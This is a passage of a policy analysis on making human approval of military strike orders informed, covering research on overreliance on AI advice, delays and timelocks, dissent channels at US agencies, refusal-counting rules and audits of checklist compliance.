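Most of the evidence on the signer's own thinking comes from experiments with AI advice. An early study, *To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021), showed 199 people pictures of meals and asked them to replace the ingredient highest in carbohydrates. A simulated AI suggested answers, identifying the right ingredient 75 percent of the time. Some participants saw its suggestion immediately, with an explanation. Others had to wait 30 seconds for it, choose their own answer first, or click a button to request it.

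When the AI was wrong, participants who were immediately shown its suggestion chose the same wrong ingredient 64 percent of the time, compared with 48 percent for the other three designs. Those designs raised the share of correct choices from 8 to 27 percent, but people who had no AI got 49 percent right on the same questions. The three designs thus undid a little less than half of the damage from bad advice. They made no significant difference to accuracy across all the questions, and participants tended to dislike the designs that helped most.

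Results for the three designs did not differ significantly, so the experiment can't show whether waiting itself helped. Someone who looks at a picture for 30 seconds may well choose an answer while waiting, which is nearly the same as having to decide first.

*Adjust for Trust* (2025) tested a pause after the advice. Participants answered science questions with a simulated assistant and rated their trust in it as they went along. Whenever a rating was above 8 out of 10, the program showed the advice and made the participant wait 10 seconds before answering. This reduced reliance on wrong advice and improved accuracy. A 10-second message before the advice, "The AI is thinking...", had little effect. But the researchers showed it only to people with low trust, hoping they would accept good advice more often, so the result is weak evidence on whether a wait before the advice would help a signer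 who trusts the machine too much.

People can also use extra time to convince themselves that the machine's answer is right. In *Raising the Stakes* (2025), participants with more at stake took longer to decide but tended to follow wrong advice more often.

Research suggests that removing time pressure has a modest benefit. In *Stuck on Suggestions*, Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026) asked 28 pathology experts to estimate the percentage of tumor cells in 20 images. The experts worked alone at first and repeated the task two weeks later with an AI's estimates. For half the images, they had a 10-second countdown. Reliance on the AI, measured from 0 (ignoring it) to 1 (adopting its answer), averaged 0.48 without the countdown and 0.54 with it. For example, if an expert's own estimate was 20 percent and the AI's was 60, the final answer would be about 39 percent without the countdown and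 about 42 percent with it.

The AI made the experts more accurate overall. But in about 7 percent of cases, wrong advice led them to abandon a correct judgment about whether an image was above or below a 25 percent threshold used in genetic testing. This happened equally often with and without the countdown. The errors in those cases were larger with the countdown, averaging 28 percentage points instead of 19, although each condition had only 19 such cases.

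Most other research also finds that people rely on machines more when they are short of time. *Offloading Score* (2026) cites seven studies that found this, but Rosbach and colleagues mention one from 2022 that found the opposite. A delay therefore probably reduces a signer's reliance on the targeting software only a little.

There is a clearer reason to make signers decide before they see the advice. *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026) found this effect even when the advice was wrong and participants earned money for correct answers. A signer who sees a score of 94 percent may forget that they had no idea whether the workshop was still there.

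Still, people who reach the right answer on their own may not stick to it. In *Emerging Reliance Behaviors in Human-AI Content Grounded Data Generation* (Ashktorab, Desmond and colleagues, 2025), 34 people wrote answers to personnel questions with help from a language model. In some tasks, they had to read the source document or draft their own answer before they saw the model's. These steps improved the answers overall but did not significantly reduce the harm from the model's false statements. Participants often added the model's text to their own correct answer, even when the two conflicted. A colonel who writes "the workshop may have moved" could likewise add "software 94 percent confident" underneath.

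The evidence for making people give reasons is the weakest. Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026) had 214 people review plans and drafts that an AI had written. Some had to identify the plan's assumptions, some had to say what would happen if a step changed, some did both, and some did neither. People who looked for assumptions accepted faulty drafts less often than people who answered the what-if questions, but not significantly less often than people with no questions. When the researchers adjusted for differences between participants, the assumptions group came out less accurate than the group with no questions. Relying on either result would be unwise.

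None of the enforced pauses in these experiments lasted longer than 30 seconds, and only the pathologists were experts at their task. Applying the findings to a colonel with two hours is guesswork, but they suggest an easy precaution. The display could hide the 94 percent score until the colonel has heard the critics and written down how likely it is that the warehouse still holds drone parts, with "I don't know" as an acceptable answer. The critics can save their objections to the score until it is shown. The estimate should stay private, so that the colonel feels free to change it. A colonel who changes the estimate after seeing the score should explain why in a sentence, which will make it easy to notice if the only reason is that the score was high.

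### What gun purchases can and cannot show

The best field evidence on delays of several days comes from laws that make buyers wait before collecting a gun. In *Handgun waiting periods reduce gun deaths*, Luca, Malhotra and Poliquin (2017) examined changes in US state laws since 1970. They estimated that waiting periods reduce gun homicides by about 17 percent and gun suicides by 7 to 11 percent, though the suicide estimate depended more on the statistical model. A federal law that temporarily imposed a waiting period on some states from 1994 gave further support, but it also required background checks, so it was not a clean test of waiting alone.

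This is impressive for a policy that does not change who may own a gun. The likely explanation is that some buyers are angry or desperate, and the feeling passes within days even if they learn nothing new while they wait.

Officials approving a strike are usually in a different position. Order 114 came from a planning staff that would want to destroy the warehouse next week as much as tonight, so a delay would change nothing unless someone used it to find the pumping station or take a new picture. The gun evidence is more relevant to retaliation, because leaders may be angry in the days after an attack and want to hit back quickly, and a short wait might calm them. Even then, a leader's anger may fade while public demands for revenge grow.

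A gun buyer also has to return to the shop, so a buyer who changes their mind doesn't have to do anything. But an order in a timelock that executes automatically goes ahead unless someone intervenes. That is a good reason to make military approvals lapse when nobody completes the final recheck.

### What a delay costs

The most obvious drawback of a delay is that some targets get away. Suppose that 50 of every 1,000 orders have a serious flaw, that inspectors catch 10 of them during a six-hour timelock, and that 30 valid targets escape in the meantime. The timelock is worth having only if stopping one flawed strike matters more than losing three valid targets. Almost no targets are lost in six hours if they are warehouses and bridges, so the delay is worthwhile even if inspectors catch very few flaws. It may not be worthwhile for vehicles, so the command should set the delay separately for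 each class of target.

The delay should also be long enough for the checks that could change the decision. A call to the engineer about the pumping station takes minutes, but a reconnaissance flight takes two days. A six-hour delay leaves plenty of time for the call but not enough for the flight, so signers who want new pictures have to withhold approval until they get them. Lengthening the delay does only harm if nobody can learn anything in the added hours.

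Facts go out of date during the wait. If there is a 2 percent chance each hour that a family moves into an empty house next to the target, the chance of someone living there reaches about 20 percent after 11 hours, the time between the briefing on Order 114 and the strike at 02:00. A long delay without a recheck can therefore put civilians in more danger than a quick approval would.

A badly designed delay can also prevent people from correcting a mistake. In February 2026, a change approved by Moonwell's voters caused the platform to price a token at $1.12 instead of about $2,200. According to The Defiant's *Moonwell loses $8.7 million to Mamo price manipulation on Base*, contributors caught the error in four minutes and tightened the platform's limits, but correcting the price required a five-day vote and timelock. Moonwell was left with $1.78 million in bad debt. According to Rekt's *Moonwell*,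 the faulty change had passed human and AI reviews before the vote.

A command can avoid this by applying the delay only to orders that start or widen the use of force. Anyone authorized to stop an attack should be able to do so immediately. Adding a hospital to the no-strike list should take effect at once, but removing one should be subject to the delay.

An order is more likely to leak the more people know about it and the longer they know. If the enemy learns of the strike, it can move the drone parts, or move civilians in. The command can limit inspection to a few named people, but each person it excludes might have been the one who knew about the pumping station. It may be safer to schedule the wait before anyone arms aircraft or briefs the squadron, since those preparations can also reveal a strike.

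A signer can also ignore the file for two hours, then come back and click. As with the 30-minute hold on a thousand orders a day, the order has waited but received no more attention. Software can record whether the signer opened the file, but not whether they read it. It is more useful to ask the signer, when the button becomes active, which of the critics' objections the planners answered least well, because a signer who has not read the file will struggle to answer.

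Some evidence supports asking such questions only occasionally. *Adjust for Trust* also tested explanations that argued against the AI's answer. They reduced mistaken reliance when participants saw them only at moments of high trust, but helped less when participants saw them every time. Commands should therefore keep long delays and hard questions for the orders that most need them.

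## Giving objectors a protected channel and the power to stop an order

A delay gives people time to find a flaw, but they also need a way to act on it. The engineer who knew about the pumping station and the analyst who doubted the old image had no say in approving Order 114. The colonel had a say, but had seen what happened to an officer who held up one of the general's orders.

A dissent channel can give objectors the power to be heard by whoever decides, to require an answer, and to halt the order until someone resolves the objection. US institutions differ in which of these powers they grant.

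| Procedure | Heard? | Answered? | Able to halt? |
|---|---|---|---|
| State Department's Dissent Channel | Yes, by the secretary of state's staff | Yes, normally within 60 working days | No |
| Non-concurrence at the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which licenses reactors | Yes, before the decision | Yes, in writing | Only until managers have answered |
| The same commission's differing professional opinion | Yes, by a review panel | Yes, with a right of appeal | Not automatically |
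| NASA's technical authorities | Yes, up to the head of the agency | Yes | Often, though the head of the agency can overrule them |
| Military lawyers | Yes, by the commander | No | No |
| A soldier who refuses an unlawful order | Not necessarily | No | Only the soldier's own part in it |

### The State Department's Dissent Channel

The State Department set up the federal government's oldest dissent channel in 1971, during the Vietnam War. *Stifling Dissent* (Van Schooten and Schwellenbach, 2020), a study for the watchdog group Project On Government Oversight, reports that the department's leaders worried about leaks and thought diplomats had too few ways to disagree. William Macomber, a senior official, called the right of dissent very important but added, "we want to keep it in the house". At first nobody had to act on a dissent. The chair of the Open Forum, an office for alternative policy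 ideas, objected, according to the Foreign Service Journal (2023). In April 1972 the department made its Policy Planning Staff responsible for handling each message.

The rules in the U.S. Department of State's *Dissent Channel* (1998) let any US citizen on the department's staff, but not contractors, send a message about foreign policy without a supervisor's clearance. Policy Planning must acknowledge it within two working days, pass it to the secretary of state and a few other senior officials, and normally send a substantive reply within 30 to 60 working days. Supervisors may not mention a dissent unfavorably in an evaluation. The inspector general investigates reports of reprisal, and anyone who retaliates or reveals an author's name faces discipline. The department's manual still directed staff to the channel in April 2026.

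These rules do not suspend the policy while the author waits. A reply after 60 working days, or about twelve weeks, may be soon enough for a policy that will last for years, but it would be too late for an air strike. The U.S. Department of State's ordinary clearance rules are a better model for military orders. If one office disagrees with another's proposal, the office in charge must pass the dissent to the superior who makes the final decision. An approval process could likewise attach each unresolved objection to the effects statement, so that everyone who signs the order sees the objection too.

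Diplomats rarely use the channel. They sent an average of almost nine messages a year between 1972 and 2017, with a record of 33 in 1977, according to The Foreign Service Journal. The State Department had about 25,000 American employees in 2017, so that average is roughly one message a year for every 2,800 people. Many diplomats see the channel as a last resort. Joseph Cassidy, a former diplomat, advised a colleague not to use it unless the issue was the most important of her career.

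### What the cables achieved

The Congressional Research Service's *The U.S. Department of State's "Dissent Channel"* (2017) concludes that the dissent messages known to the public rarely affected policy. In 1971 Archer Blood, the US consul general in what is now Bangladesh, and 20 of his staff urged the Nixon administration to act against "selective genocide" there. The administration kept its policy and had Blood reassigned to Washington. Dissents over the invasion of Iraq and the war in Syria did not change policy either, although Secretary of State John Kerry met several of the people who wrote the Syria message.

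The one apparent success is doubtful. The Congressional Research Service says that a leaked 1992 Dissent Channel message on Bosnia has been credited with helping to bring about the Dayton Accords, which ended the war there in 1995. The description closely fits a letter that 12 officials sent to Secretary of State Warren Christopher in April 1993, and they did not use the channel. (Other officials wrote dissent memos about Yugoslavia in 1992, so the service may mean one of those.)

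Janet Bogue, one of the 12, describes the episode in the Association for Diplomatic Studies and Training's *Janet Bogue* (2025). Her superiors had been rewriting memos to play down the atrocities, so the group wrote directly to Christopher and asked for military action against the forces besieging Sarajevo. An aide handed him the letter through his car window on a Friday evening. He met the group on Monday, and on Thursday the letter was in *The New York Times*. Bogue is reluctant to say the letter changed policy. The government did most of what it proposed within about a year, but much had happened in Bosnia by then. Another signer told *The Foreign Service Journal* (2013) that the letter helped create the climate for the change.

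The Bosnia letter got a hearing in three days because it bypassed the managers who had been filtering the facts. A dissent channel for military orders has to do the same. If the analyst's doubts about Order 114 have to go through the unit that wrote the file, they may never reach a signer.

In January 2017 diplomats drafted a dissent against President Trump's ban on travelers from seven mainly Muslim countries and emailed it to embassies around the world. Lawfare published the draft before they submitted it. The White House press secretary, Sean Spicer, said the dissenters "should either get with the program or they can go". About 900 people had signed by the time the memo reached the State Department's leaders, according to *900 State Department Officials Are Reportedly Protesting Against Trump’s Travel Ban* (Toh, 2017). Van Schooten and Schwellenbach put the final number at over 1,000.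 The memo did not lead the administration to change course, but courts blocked the first version of the ban within days.

A dissent cable in March 2025 opposed the dismantling of USAID, the US foreign aid agency. More than 700 people had signed it, some anonymously, by the time it leaked to the press, according to The Bulwark's *Hundreds of State Dept. Officials Sign Dissent Cable*. They asked the government to restore foreign aid and stop laying off the agency's staff. The Foreign Service Journal (2026) credits the cable with prompting inquiries in Congress, but USAID stopped running aid programs in July 2025. Eric Burkett, who helped write the cable, was proud to have taken a stand "no matter how fruitless it appears to have been". Andrea Capellán, who also helped write it, said the secretary of state had publicly denied that it existed.

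These cases probably understate the channel's influence, because leaked messages tend to oppose policies a president is already committed to. Successes that drew no publicity would be harder to see, such as a 2017 message about screening visa applicants that supplied talking points for meetings with White House staff. The State Department says that dissents often contribute to policy reviews, but outsiders cannot check this because it keeps recent messages secret.

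### Fear of reprisal

The ban on retaliation has not removed the fear of it. Van Schooten and Schwellenbach describe two cases in which the department confirmed reprisals. In 1978 an employment board found that the ambassador to Australia had punished Arthur Purcell, a labor officer, for his dissents and helped push him into retirement. The board removed several poor ratings from Purcell's file, but the ambassador stayed in the post for three more years. In 1994 the ambassador to Ireland, Jean Kennedy Smith, retaliated against two subordinates who had dissented when she supported a visa for the leader of Sinn Féin. She received a formal reprimand and kept her job.

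Not every dissenter suffers for it. Bethany Milton, the main author of the travel-ban memo, said she never felt anyone had retaliated against her, though she believed one colleague had been less fortunate. Christopher made Bogue his speechwriter, but Bogue's immediate bosses were angry, and most of the group soon had to find other jobs in the department. Diplomats, like military officers, must win promotion within a set time or leave, so a supervisor can end a career with lukewarm reviews that never mention the dissent.

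The climate for dissent has worsened since 2025. In *Trust is Gone* (2026), a survey by the American Foreign Service Association, the diplomats' union, some respondents said their reports had to match Washington's political views and that unwelcome news went unreported. Only about one in six of the members who received the survey replied, so it cannot show how common this is. In October, *The Steady State Asks State Department Office of Inspector General to Investigate* (2026) called for an inquiry into news reports that officials had asked candidates for promotion how they voted. The State Department denies the reports. An officer who believes them will still expect to suffer for dissenting, whatever protection the rules offer.

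### Reactors and space shuttles

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission gives objectors more rights. An employee who disagrees with a draft decision can refuse to concur and explain why in writing. Managers must answer in writing before issuing the decision, although they can issue it unchanged. If the agency has already taken a position, an employee can file a *differing professional opinion*. Under the commission's 2015 handbook, a panel reviews the opinion, with one member chosen from a list the objector supplies. A senior manager then decides, and the objector can appeal. Objectors can also ask the agency to publish their opinion and its reply, with or without their name.

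Michael Peck, a former resident inspector at the Diablo Canyon nuclear plant in California, used this procedure in 2013. He argued that earthquakes on newly studied faults could shake the plant harder than its license allowed for, and that the reactors should shut down until their operator had shown they were safe. A panel disagreed, and the agency rejected his appeal in September 2014. Peck got a far more thorough answer than most diplomats do, but the reactors kept running while the agency considered his case. If he had been right, the public would have been in danger for more than a year.

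NASA lost the space shuttle *Columbia* and its seven astronauts in February 2003. Foam had struck the left wing during launch, and engineers wanted images of the damage while the shuttle was in orbit. The accident investigation board counted three requests for images, none of which was fulfilled. One engineer wrote an email warning of grave danger but never sent it because he did not want to bypass his superiors. The board concluded that NASA needed a technical authority with no responsibility for cost or schedule, and that only this authority should be able to waive technical requirements.

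NASA now has technical authorities for engineering, safety and health, with funding separate from the projects they check. A project manager who wants to ignore a requirement needs their agreement, and either side can take a disagreement up to the head of the agency. But a project may go ahead at its own risk while the dispute continues, as long as the next level of management knows.

The first serious test came in 2006, when NASA's chief engineer and its chief safety officer both recommended against launching the shuttle *Discovery* because more foam might come loose. Michael Griffin, the head of NASA, overruled them. They did not fight the decision, because the crew could have sheltered on the space station if foam had damaged the shuttle. *Discovery* returned safely, though that does not prove Griffin judged the risk correctly. The procedure still worked as a dissent channel should, because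 Griffin made an informed decision under his own name after hearing objections from people whose budget did not depend on the launch.

Militaries can adopt NASA's separate funding for objectors and its rule that an objection moves up the chain until someone with authority resolves it. NASA also lets a project proceed at its own risk in the meantime, but this would be a mistake for a strike, because the risk falls mainly on other people.

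### What soldiers may refuse

US service members must obey lawful orders. Under the Manual for Courts-Martial, the US military's rulebook for criminal trials, courts infer that an order to perform a military duty is lawful, and it is "disobeyed at the peril of the subordinate". The inference does not cover a patently illegal order, such as one to commit a crime. Obeying such an order is no defense if a person of ordinary sense would have known it was unlawful. A court-martial convicted Lieutenant William Calley of murder in 1971 for killings at My Lai in Vietnam, where US troops massacred hundreds of villagers, although he claimed to have acted on orders.

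This duty is meant to prevent atrocities and gives little protection against mistakes. Order 114 looks like an ordinary attack on a military target. An officer who thinks the image is too old has a good reason to ask questions, but probably no legal right to disobey. An officer who believes the order extends some surveillance flights cannot recognize a crime in it.

Even an order that resembles a textbook example of illegality can be contentious. The Pentagon's law-of-war manual gives firing on shipwrecked people as an example of a clearly illegal order. On 2 September 2025, US forces attacked a boat in the Caribbean that they suspected of carrying drugs, then struck it again and killed two survivors. The White House said the admiral in charge had acted lawfully to make sure the boat was destroyed. A junior officer who wanted to refuse would have had to decide within minutes that the order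 was illegal, and a court-martial might later have ruled on whether the officer was right.

A signer can be in a stronger position than a soldier who receives an order. If the rules require independent judgment from five officers, an officer who withholds a signature is doing the job rather than disobeying anyone. The rules should make this explicit and forbid anyone to order a signer to approve.

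Whistleblower law does not fully protect objectors. The Military Whistleblower Protection Act forbids reprisals against service members who tell Congress or an inspector general about certain kinds of wrongdoing, such as lawbreaking, gross mismanagement or a specific danger to public safety. An objection that an image is too old may not qualify. Civilian employees have some protection if they refuse an order that they reasonably believe breaks the law, but Van Schooten and Schwellenbach point out that the statutes often don't cover disagreements over policy. In 2019, two members of Congress tried to create a protected dissent channel for the Defense Department. The attempt failed, and one of them reintroduced the proposal in 2020.

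### Military lawyers and inspectors general

Additional Protocol I requires countries to make legal advisers available to commanders. In the US forces, military lawyers review many strikes in advance, and a 2004 law bars Defense Department officials from interfering with their independent advice. Commanders have reason to take a lawyer's objection seriously because if they ignore it, they may have to explain why to an investigator. But the commander still decides, and nobody has to answer the objection in writing.

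NBC News reported in November 2025 that the senior military lawyer at US Southern Command, which covers Latin America, had warned before the boat strikes began that they could amount to extrajudicial killings and expose participants to prosecution. According to NBC, more senior officials, including some at the Justice Department, overruled the lawyer. Pentagon spokesman Sean Parnell denied that any lawyer with knowledge of the operations had raised concerns about their legality with lawyers in the chain of command. The administration says the strikes are lawful because the United States is in an armed conflict with drug cartels.

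A rule requiring the objection and the answer to be in writing would have left a document that could settle who was telling the truth. It might not have prevented the strikes, since the Justice Department's lawyers supported them. But if the commander had been unable to proceed until someone answered the objection, an official would at least have had to sign their name to a rejection.

President Trump dismissed about 17 inspectors general in January 2025, including the Pentagon's. A federal judge later ruled the dismissals unlawful but did not reinstate the inspectors general. In February 2025, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth moved to replace the top lawyers of the Army, Navy and Air Force, and told reporters that he did not want "roadblocks" to the president's orders. In September, he announced an end to anonymous complaints to inspectors general and tighter limits on people who complain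 repeatedly, arguing that poor performers had abused the system.

Hegseth is right that a baseless complaint can stall an innocent officer's career for months, and faster decisions would address that. But ending anonymity removes the protection that frightened officers need most. New top lawyers may give honest advice, but every lawyer below them has now seen that a general can lose his post for having a reputation for raising obstacles.

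### How many refusals should stop an order?

The rule for counting refusals matters as much as the freedom to refuse. Suppose an order has a serious flaw, each of five signers independently has a 40 percent chance of spotting it, and anyone who spots it refuses. Under a three-of-five rule, the order fails only if at least three signers refuse. The chance of that is about 32 percent (23.0 percent for exactly three refusals, 7.7 percent for four and 1.0 percent for five).

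A single reviewer would have stopped the order 40 percent of the time. Requiring three of five signatures makes the review weaker, because one or two signers can find the flaw and still be outvoted. The rule does help prevent a thief with two keys from launching a strike.

If any one refusal can pause the order, the chance of catching the flaw rises to 92 percent (1 − 0.6⁵), because all five signers would have to miss the flaw for it to get through. False alarms also become more common. If each signer wrongly refuses 2 percent of sound orders, the five together will pause about 10 percent of them. The last two columns below assume that 50 of every 1,000 orders have a serious flaw.

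| Refusals needed | Flawed orders caught | Sound orders held up | Flawed orders caught per 1,000 orders | Sound orders held up per 1,000 orders |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One | 92% | 9.6% | 46 | 91 |
| Two | 66% | 0.4% | 33 | 4 |
| Three | 32% | Less than 0.01% | 16 | Almost none |

One refusal should be enough to pause an order, while cancelling it can require more. Requiring two refusals would be a good compromise if a refusal cancelled the order, but a pause does much less harm. If a sound order goes ahead after waiting an hour for someone to answer the objection, the force loses little unless the target is about to move.

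If one refusal were enough to pause any of the 1,000 orders, someone would have to resolve about 137 pauses a day. At an hour each, that would take 17 people working eight hours. Limiting the rule to the 50 most serious orders would reduce this to about seven pauses a day, assuming those orders are flawed at the same rate, and one duty officer could almost handle them alone.

All five signers must look at the order before it takes effect. If the software releases it after the third approval, the other two may never see it, and the chance of catching the flaw under the one-refusal rule falls from 92 to 78 percent.

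The assumption of independence is even more important, and it is usually false. Suppose the file reveals the flaw only half the time, and each signer then has an 80 percent chance of noticing it. Each signer still catches 40 percent of flaws overall. But a rule that lets one refusal stop an order now catches only 50 percent of flawed orders instead of 92, because extra signers cannot find what the file leaves out. The three-of-five rule improves from 32 to 47 percent, because signers now tend to notice the flaw together. If all five rely entirely on one false display, as the signers at Bybit did, they catch no more flaws than one signer would under any rule.

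The remedy is to give signers different sources. One could speak to the analysts, another could look at the raw images, and a third could call the engineer. This also makes sincere disagreement more likely, and the experiments on authentic dissent suggest that it is more useful than an assigned objection.

Compliant signers can weaken the review as much as shared information does. If each signer is so afraid of the general that they report only half the flaws they notice, each signer's chance of refusing a flawed order falls from 40 to 20 percent. The three-of-five rule then stops 6 percent of flawed orders, while the one-refusal rule stops 67 percent. If a commander can fill three of the five posts with people who always approve, the three-of-five rule stops nothing, but the one-refusal rule still stops 64 percent if the other two signers remain independent and unafraid.

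A commander who chooses all five signers can defeat either rule. Someone outside the command should therefore appoint them for fixed terms, and the commander should not be able to remove one for refusing to sign. Signers should also submit their decisions privately, so that nobody simply follows the general.

### Obstruction and leaks

If one refusal is enough to pause an order, an officer who opposes the whole war could pause every order. This is the best argument for a high threshold, since under a three-of-five rule one obstructive signer could not pause an order alone. Three limits make such obstruction manageable while keeping the one-refusal rule. A pause should last for a set time, each signer should be able to pause an order only once unless new facts emerge, and every refusal should name a specific problem and say what would resolve it. For example, a signer could object that the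 newest image is 77 days old and that a reconnaissance flight would settle the matter, but general opposition to the campaign would not be enough.

A leak about a planned strike is more dangerous than one about foreign policy, because it could warn the enemy and get aircrews killed. At the State Department, the Bosnia letter, the Syria message, the travel-ban memo and the USAID cable all reached the press. The Foreign Service Journal (2021) quotes the president of the diplomats' union as saying that dissents should generally remain classified and within internal channels.

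The travel-ban and USAID dissents leaked while hundreds of people were passing drafts around and collecting signatures. A signer who pauses an order needs no one else's signature, and only a few people who already know about the strike have to see the objection. The Bosnia letter is a better warning, because it leaked after Christopher had shared it with other agencies, though its 12 authors had tried to keep it private. The duty officer who receives an objection should pass it only to those who can answer it.

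Nobody has good evidence on whether a dissent channel increases leaks overall. The State Department created its channel partly to reduce them, on the reasonable theory that people who get a hearing inside the department have less reason to go to a newspaper. That theory depends on objectors getting a real answer. Protection should cover the objection itself, but an officer who publishes an attack plan should still face punishment.

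### How a pause would work

Suppose Order 114 follows the timetable with a two-hour reading period and a six-hour timelock. At 17:20 the colonel refuses to sign because of the old image. The software pauses the order for up to two hours and notifies a duty officer from another command.

At 18:00 the planners point to the software's 94 percent score, but it is based on the same image, so the duty officer keeps the order paused. If the planners find no better evidence by 19:20, the order lapses, and they can resubmit it after a reconnaissance flight.

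Suppose instead that at 19:00 they produce a report from a source who saw drone parts in the warehouse that morning. The duty officer judges that this answers the objection, lifts the pause and records why. The colonel can still refuse to sign, but the order needs only three approvals. If the third arrives by 19:30, the timelock ends at 01:30, in time for the strike.

The order should lapse if nobody answers an objection, because planners could otherwise defeat any objection by ignoring it. When the target is a missile launcher about to drive away, the pause might last only two minutes, so a signer would have to object by phone. The duty officer should speak to the objector directly, because a summary written by the planners may leave out the main point.

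Although the engineer and the analyst are not signers, they should also be able to send objections straight to the duty officer, who can pause the order if an objection is serious. Letting everyone who works on a target pause the order automatically would produce too many false alarms, but each of them should be able to have an objection heard and answered before the timelock ends.

Commands should review objectors' records with care. In the example above, a signer who spots 40 percent of flaws and refuses 2 percent of sound orders would refuse 39 of every 1,000 orders, 20 of them rightly and 19 wrongly. A commander who saw that nearly half of those refusals were mistaken might consider the officer a nuisance, even though the officer had prevented 20 bad strikes. Reviewers should look for signs of bad faith, such as reasons copied from one order to the next or claims that the file plainly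 contradicts. They should be at least as suspicious of a signer who has approved 1,000 orders without refusing any.

The reviewers should come from outside the command, and promotion boards should not see the results unless the reviewers find misconduct. Since supervisors can retaliate without mentioning a refusal, the inspector general could also compare the promotions and postings of signers who refused with those of signers who did not. If those who refused are doing worse two years later, the protection has failed, and signers will probably notice this before the inspector general does.

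## Testing whether approvals are informed

Signers can skim the effects statement, sit through the briefing without thinking about it, wait out the delay and never object, and their paperwork will still be in order. To tell whether an approval was informed, an inspector needs evidence of what the signer noticed and understood. Hospitals face the same problem with surgical checklists, which researchers have studied in far more detail than military approvals.

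### Surgical checklists

In 2008 the World Health Organization introduced a 19-item checklist for surgery. The surgical team pauses before anesthesia, before the first incision and before the patient leaves the operating room. At each pause, it confirms basics aloud, such as the patient's identity, the site of the operation and whether anyone expects heavy bleeding.

Haynes, Weiser and colleagues' *A Surgical Safety Checklist to Reduce Morbidity and Mortality* (2009) compared 3,733 patients treated before eight hospitals in eight countries adopted the checklist with 3,955 treated afterwards. The death rate fell from 1.5 to 0.8 percent and the complication rate from 11.0 to 7.0 percent. The hospitals participated willingly. Each had a local researcher leading the project, and the study required management support.

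Which part of the program helped is unclear. The researchers tracked six safety steps, such as giving antibiotics on time. At one hospital, staff already performed all six for 94 percent of patients and continued at the same rate, yet complications fell from 11.6 to 7.0 percent. Better communication may explain the drop. But the study had no control group, so the hospital may have been improving anyway, or staff may have taken more care because they knew about the study.

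Ontario then tried the checklist on a much larger scale. From July 2010, it required hospitals to report publicly how often they used one. *Introduction of Surgical Safety Checklists in Ontario, Canada* (Urbach, Govindarajan and colleagues, 2014) compared more than 200,000 operations at 101 hospitals before and after each hospital introduced its checklist. The death rate fell from 0.71 to 0.65 percent and the complication rate from 3.86 to 3.82 percent, but neither change was statistically significant. The results are compatible with a reduction of up to 20 percent in the odds of death, but not with the halving that Haynes and colleagues found.

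One explanation is that staff ticked the boxes without doing the checks. Ontario's hospitals reported using the checklist in at least 98 percent of operations, a figure that Lucian Leape of the Harvard School of Public Health doubted, according to The Hospitalist's *Self-reported ‘100%’ compliance unlikely*. Urbach and colleagues cite a Dutch hospital where staff fully completed a mandatory checklist for only 39 percent of operations, and the odds of death fell only for those patients. That comparison probably exaggerates the benefit, because teams may have skipped items in the most urgent cases.

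Poor training is another possible explanation, because the province did not require formal team training. But 97 of the 101 hospitals ran an educational program or made a special effort to introduce the checklist. Training does not guarantee success either. In an American study included in *Postoperative Adverse Events Inconsistently Improved*, a review of 25 studies, teams received training, monitoring and coaching, but deaths stayed at about 1 percent.

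A smaller share of the Ontario patients were also at serious risk to begin with, since about 60 percent had outpatient surgery, compared with about 10 percent in the eight-hospital study. The Ontario researchers relied on administrative records, which can miss complications. In Longwoods, Canadian clinicians who had helped introduce the checklist objected to the Ontario study's methods and conclusions. But Urbach and colleagues point out that successful hospitals are more likely to publish their results, which would make the earlier evidence look too good.

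The best evidence that checklists work better when hospitals adopt them willingly comes from South Carolina, where every hospital could join a voluntary twelve-step program that included coaching and small-scale trials. Harvard Gazette's *South Carolina hospitals see major drop in post-surgical deaths* reports that the death rate after surgery fell from 3.38 to 2.84 percent at the 14 hospitals that completed the program, while it rose from 3.5 to 3.71 percent at the other 44. However, hospitals that finish a twelve-step program may be better managed in other ways. In Ontario, hospitals that adopted the checklist early, presumably the more enthusiastic ones, did no better than those that waited. It is plausible but unproven that a checklist loses its value when it is mandatory.

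Clearer evidence shows that records of compliance can be badly wrong. Møller, Sørensen and colleagues (2025), in *Does the Surgical Safety Checklist need a co-pilot?*, watched videos of 45 operations at a Copenhagen hospital. Staff had completed 89 percent of the checklist items according to the medical records, but only 47 percent on video. The pause before the first incision covered eight items and typically lasted about 42 seconds. The researchers counted an item only if someone said it aloud, so staff may have checked some items silently. But saying the items aloud is the point of the checklist, and the staff knew they were being filmed.

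### Time spent and refusal rates

Approval software can easily log how long each signer had an order open. If it was open for only 20 seconds, the signer can't have read a one-page effects statement. A long time proves little, since the signer may have been doing something else.

In software projects, for example, programmers increasingly review code written by AI agents before it goes into use. *Habituation at the Gate* (Yu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) followed 400 people who did this repeatedly. Between the first and second halves of each person's reviews, the typical time from submission to review rose from 3.9 to 13.5 hours. The code probably spent most of the extra hours waiting in a queue, so the increase does not show that reviewers took more care. Approvals rose from 30.1 to 36.8 percent between the same halves, and comments per review fell from about 1.0 to 0.8 over the course of people's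 reviewing. The reviewers may have become careless, or the agents may have improved and earned more approvals. The study did not measure code quality directly, so it cannot settle which explanation is right.

Refusal rates have the same weakness. AI coding agents often ask users for permission before running a command. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users of the company's coding agent approve 97 percent of these requests. That would be the right rate if 97 percent of the requests were harmless, even though it looks like rubber-stamping.

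A signer's approval rate does not show whether they can tell sound orders from flawed ones. Suppose 50 of 1,000 orders have a serious flaw. A signer who refuses exactly those 50 has a 95 percent approval rate. A signer who refuses 50 at random has the same rate but catches, on average, only two or three of the flawed orders. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) makes the same point about how often people accept AI advice.

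A high approval rate can accompany better supervision. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026) cites data showing that experienced users of Anthropic's agent turn on automatic approval more often than beginners do, but also interrupt the agent more often. These users may have learned which actions need watching.

Amendments are somewhat better evidence than refusals that a signer has read the file. A signer who asks for a smaller bomb to protect a pumping station has clearly read it. But a signer who wants to look diligent can move a strike by five minutes, so the inspector has to read a sample of amendments and ask what harm each one avoided. The inspector should also investigate sudden changes. If a signer's refusal rate drops from 4 percent to zero in the month a new general arrives, for example, the inspector should check whether the orders have improved.

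### Questions and forecasts

Asking signers to restate an order's effects can be a test as well as a safeguard. An inspector could question signers about one order in 20, chosen at random, and see whether the answers get worse late in a shift or when the queue is long. The inspector can also ask questions whose answers are not given directly in the effects statement, which a signer who has only memorized it will find hard. For Order 114, the warehouse strike, the inspector might ask what would have to be true for waiting two days to be the wrong choice.

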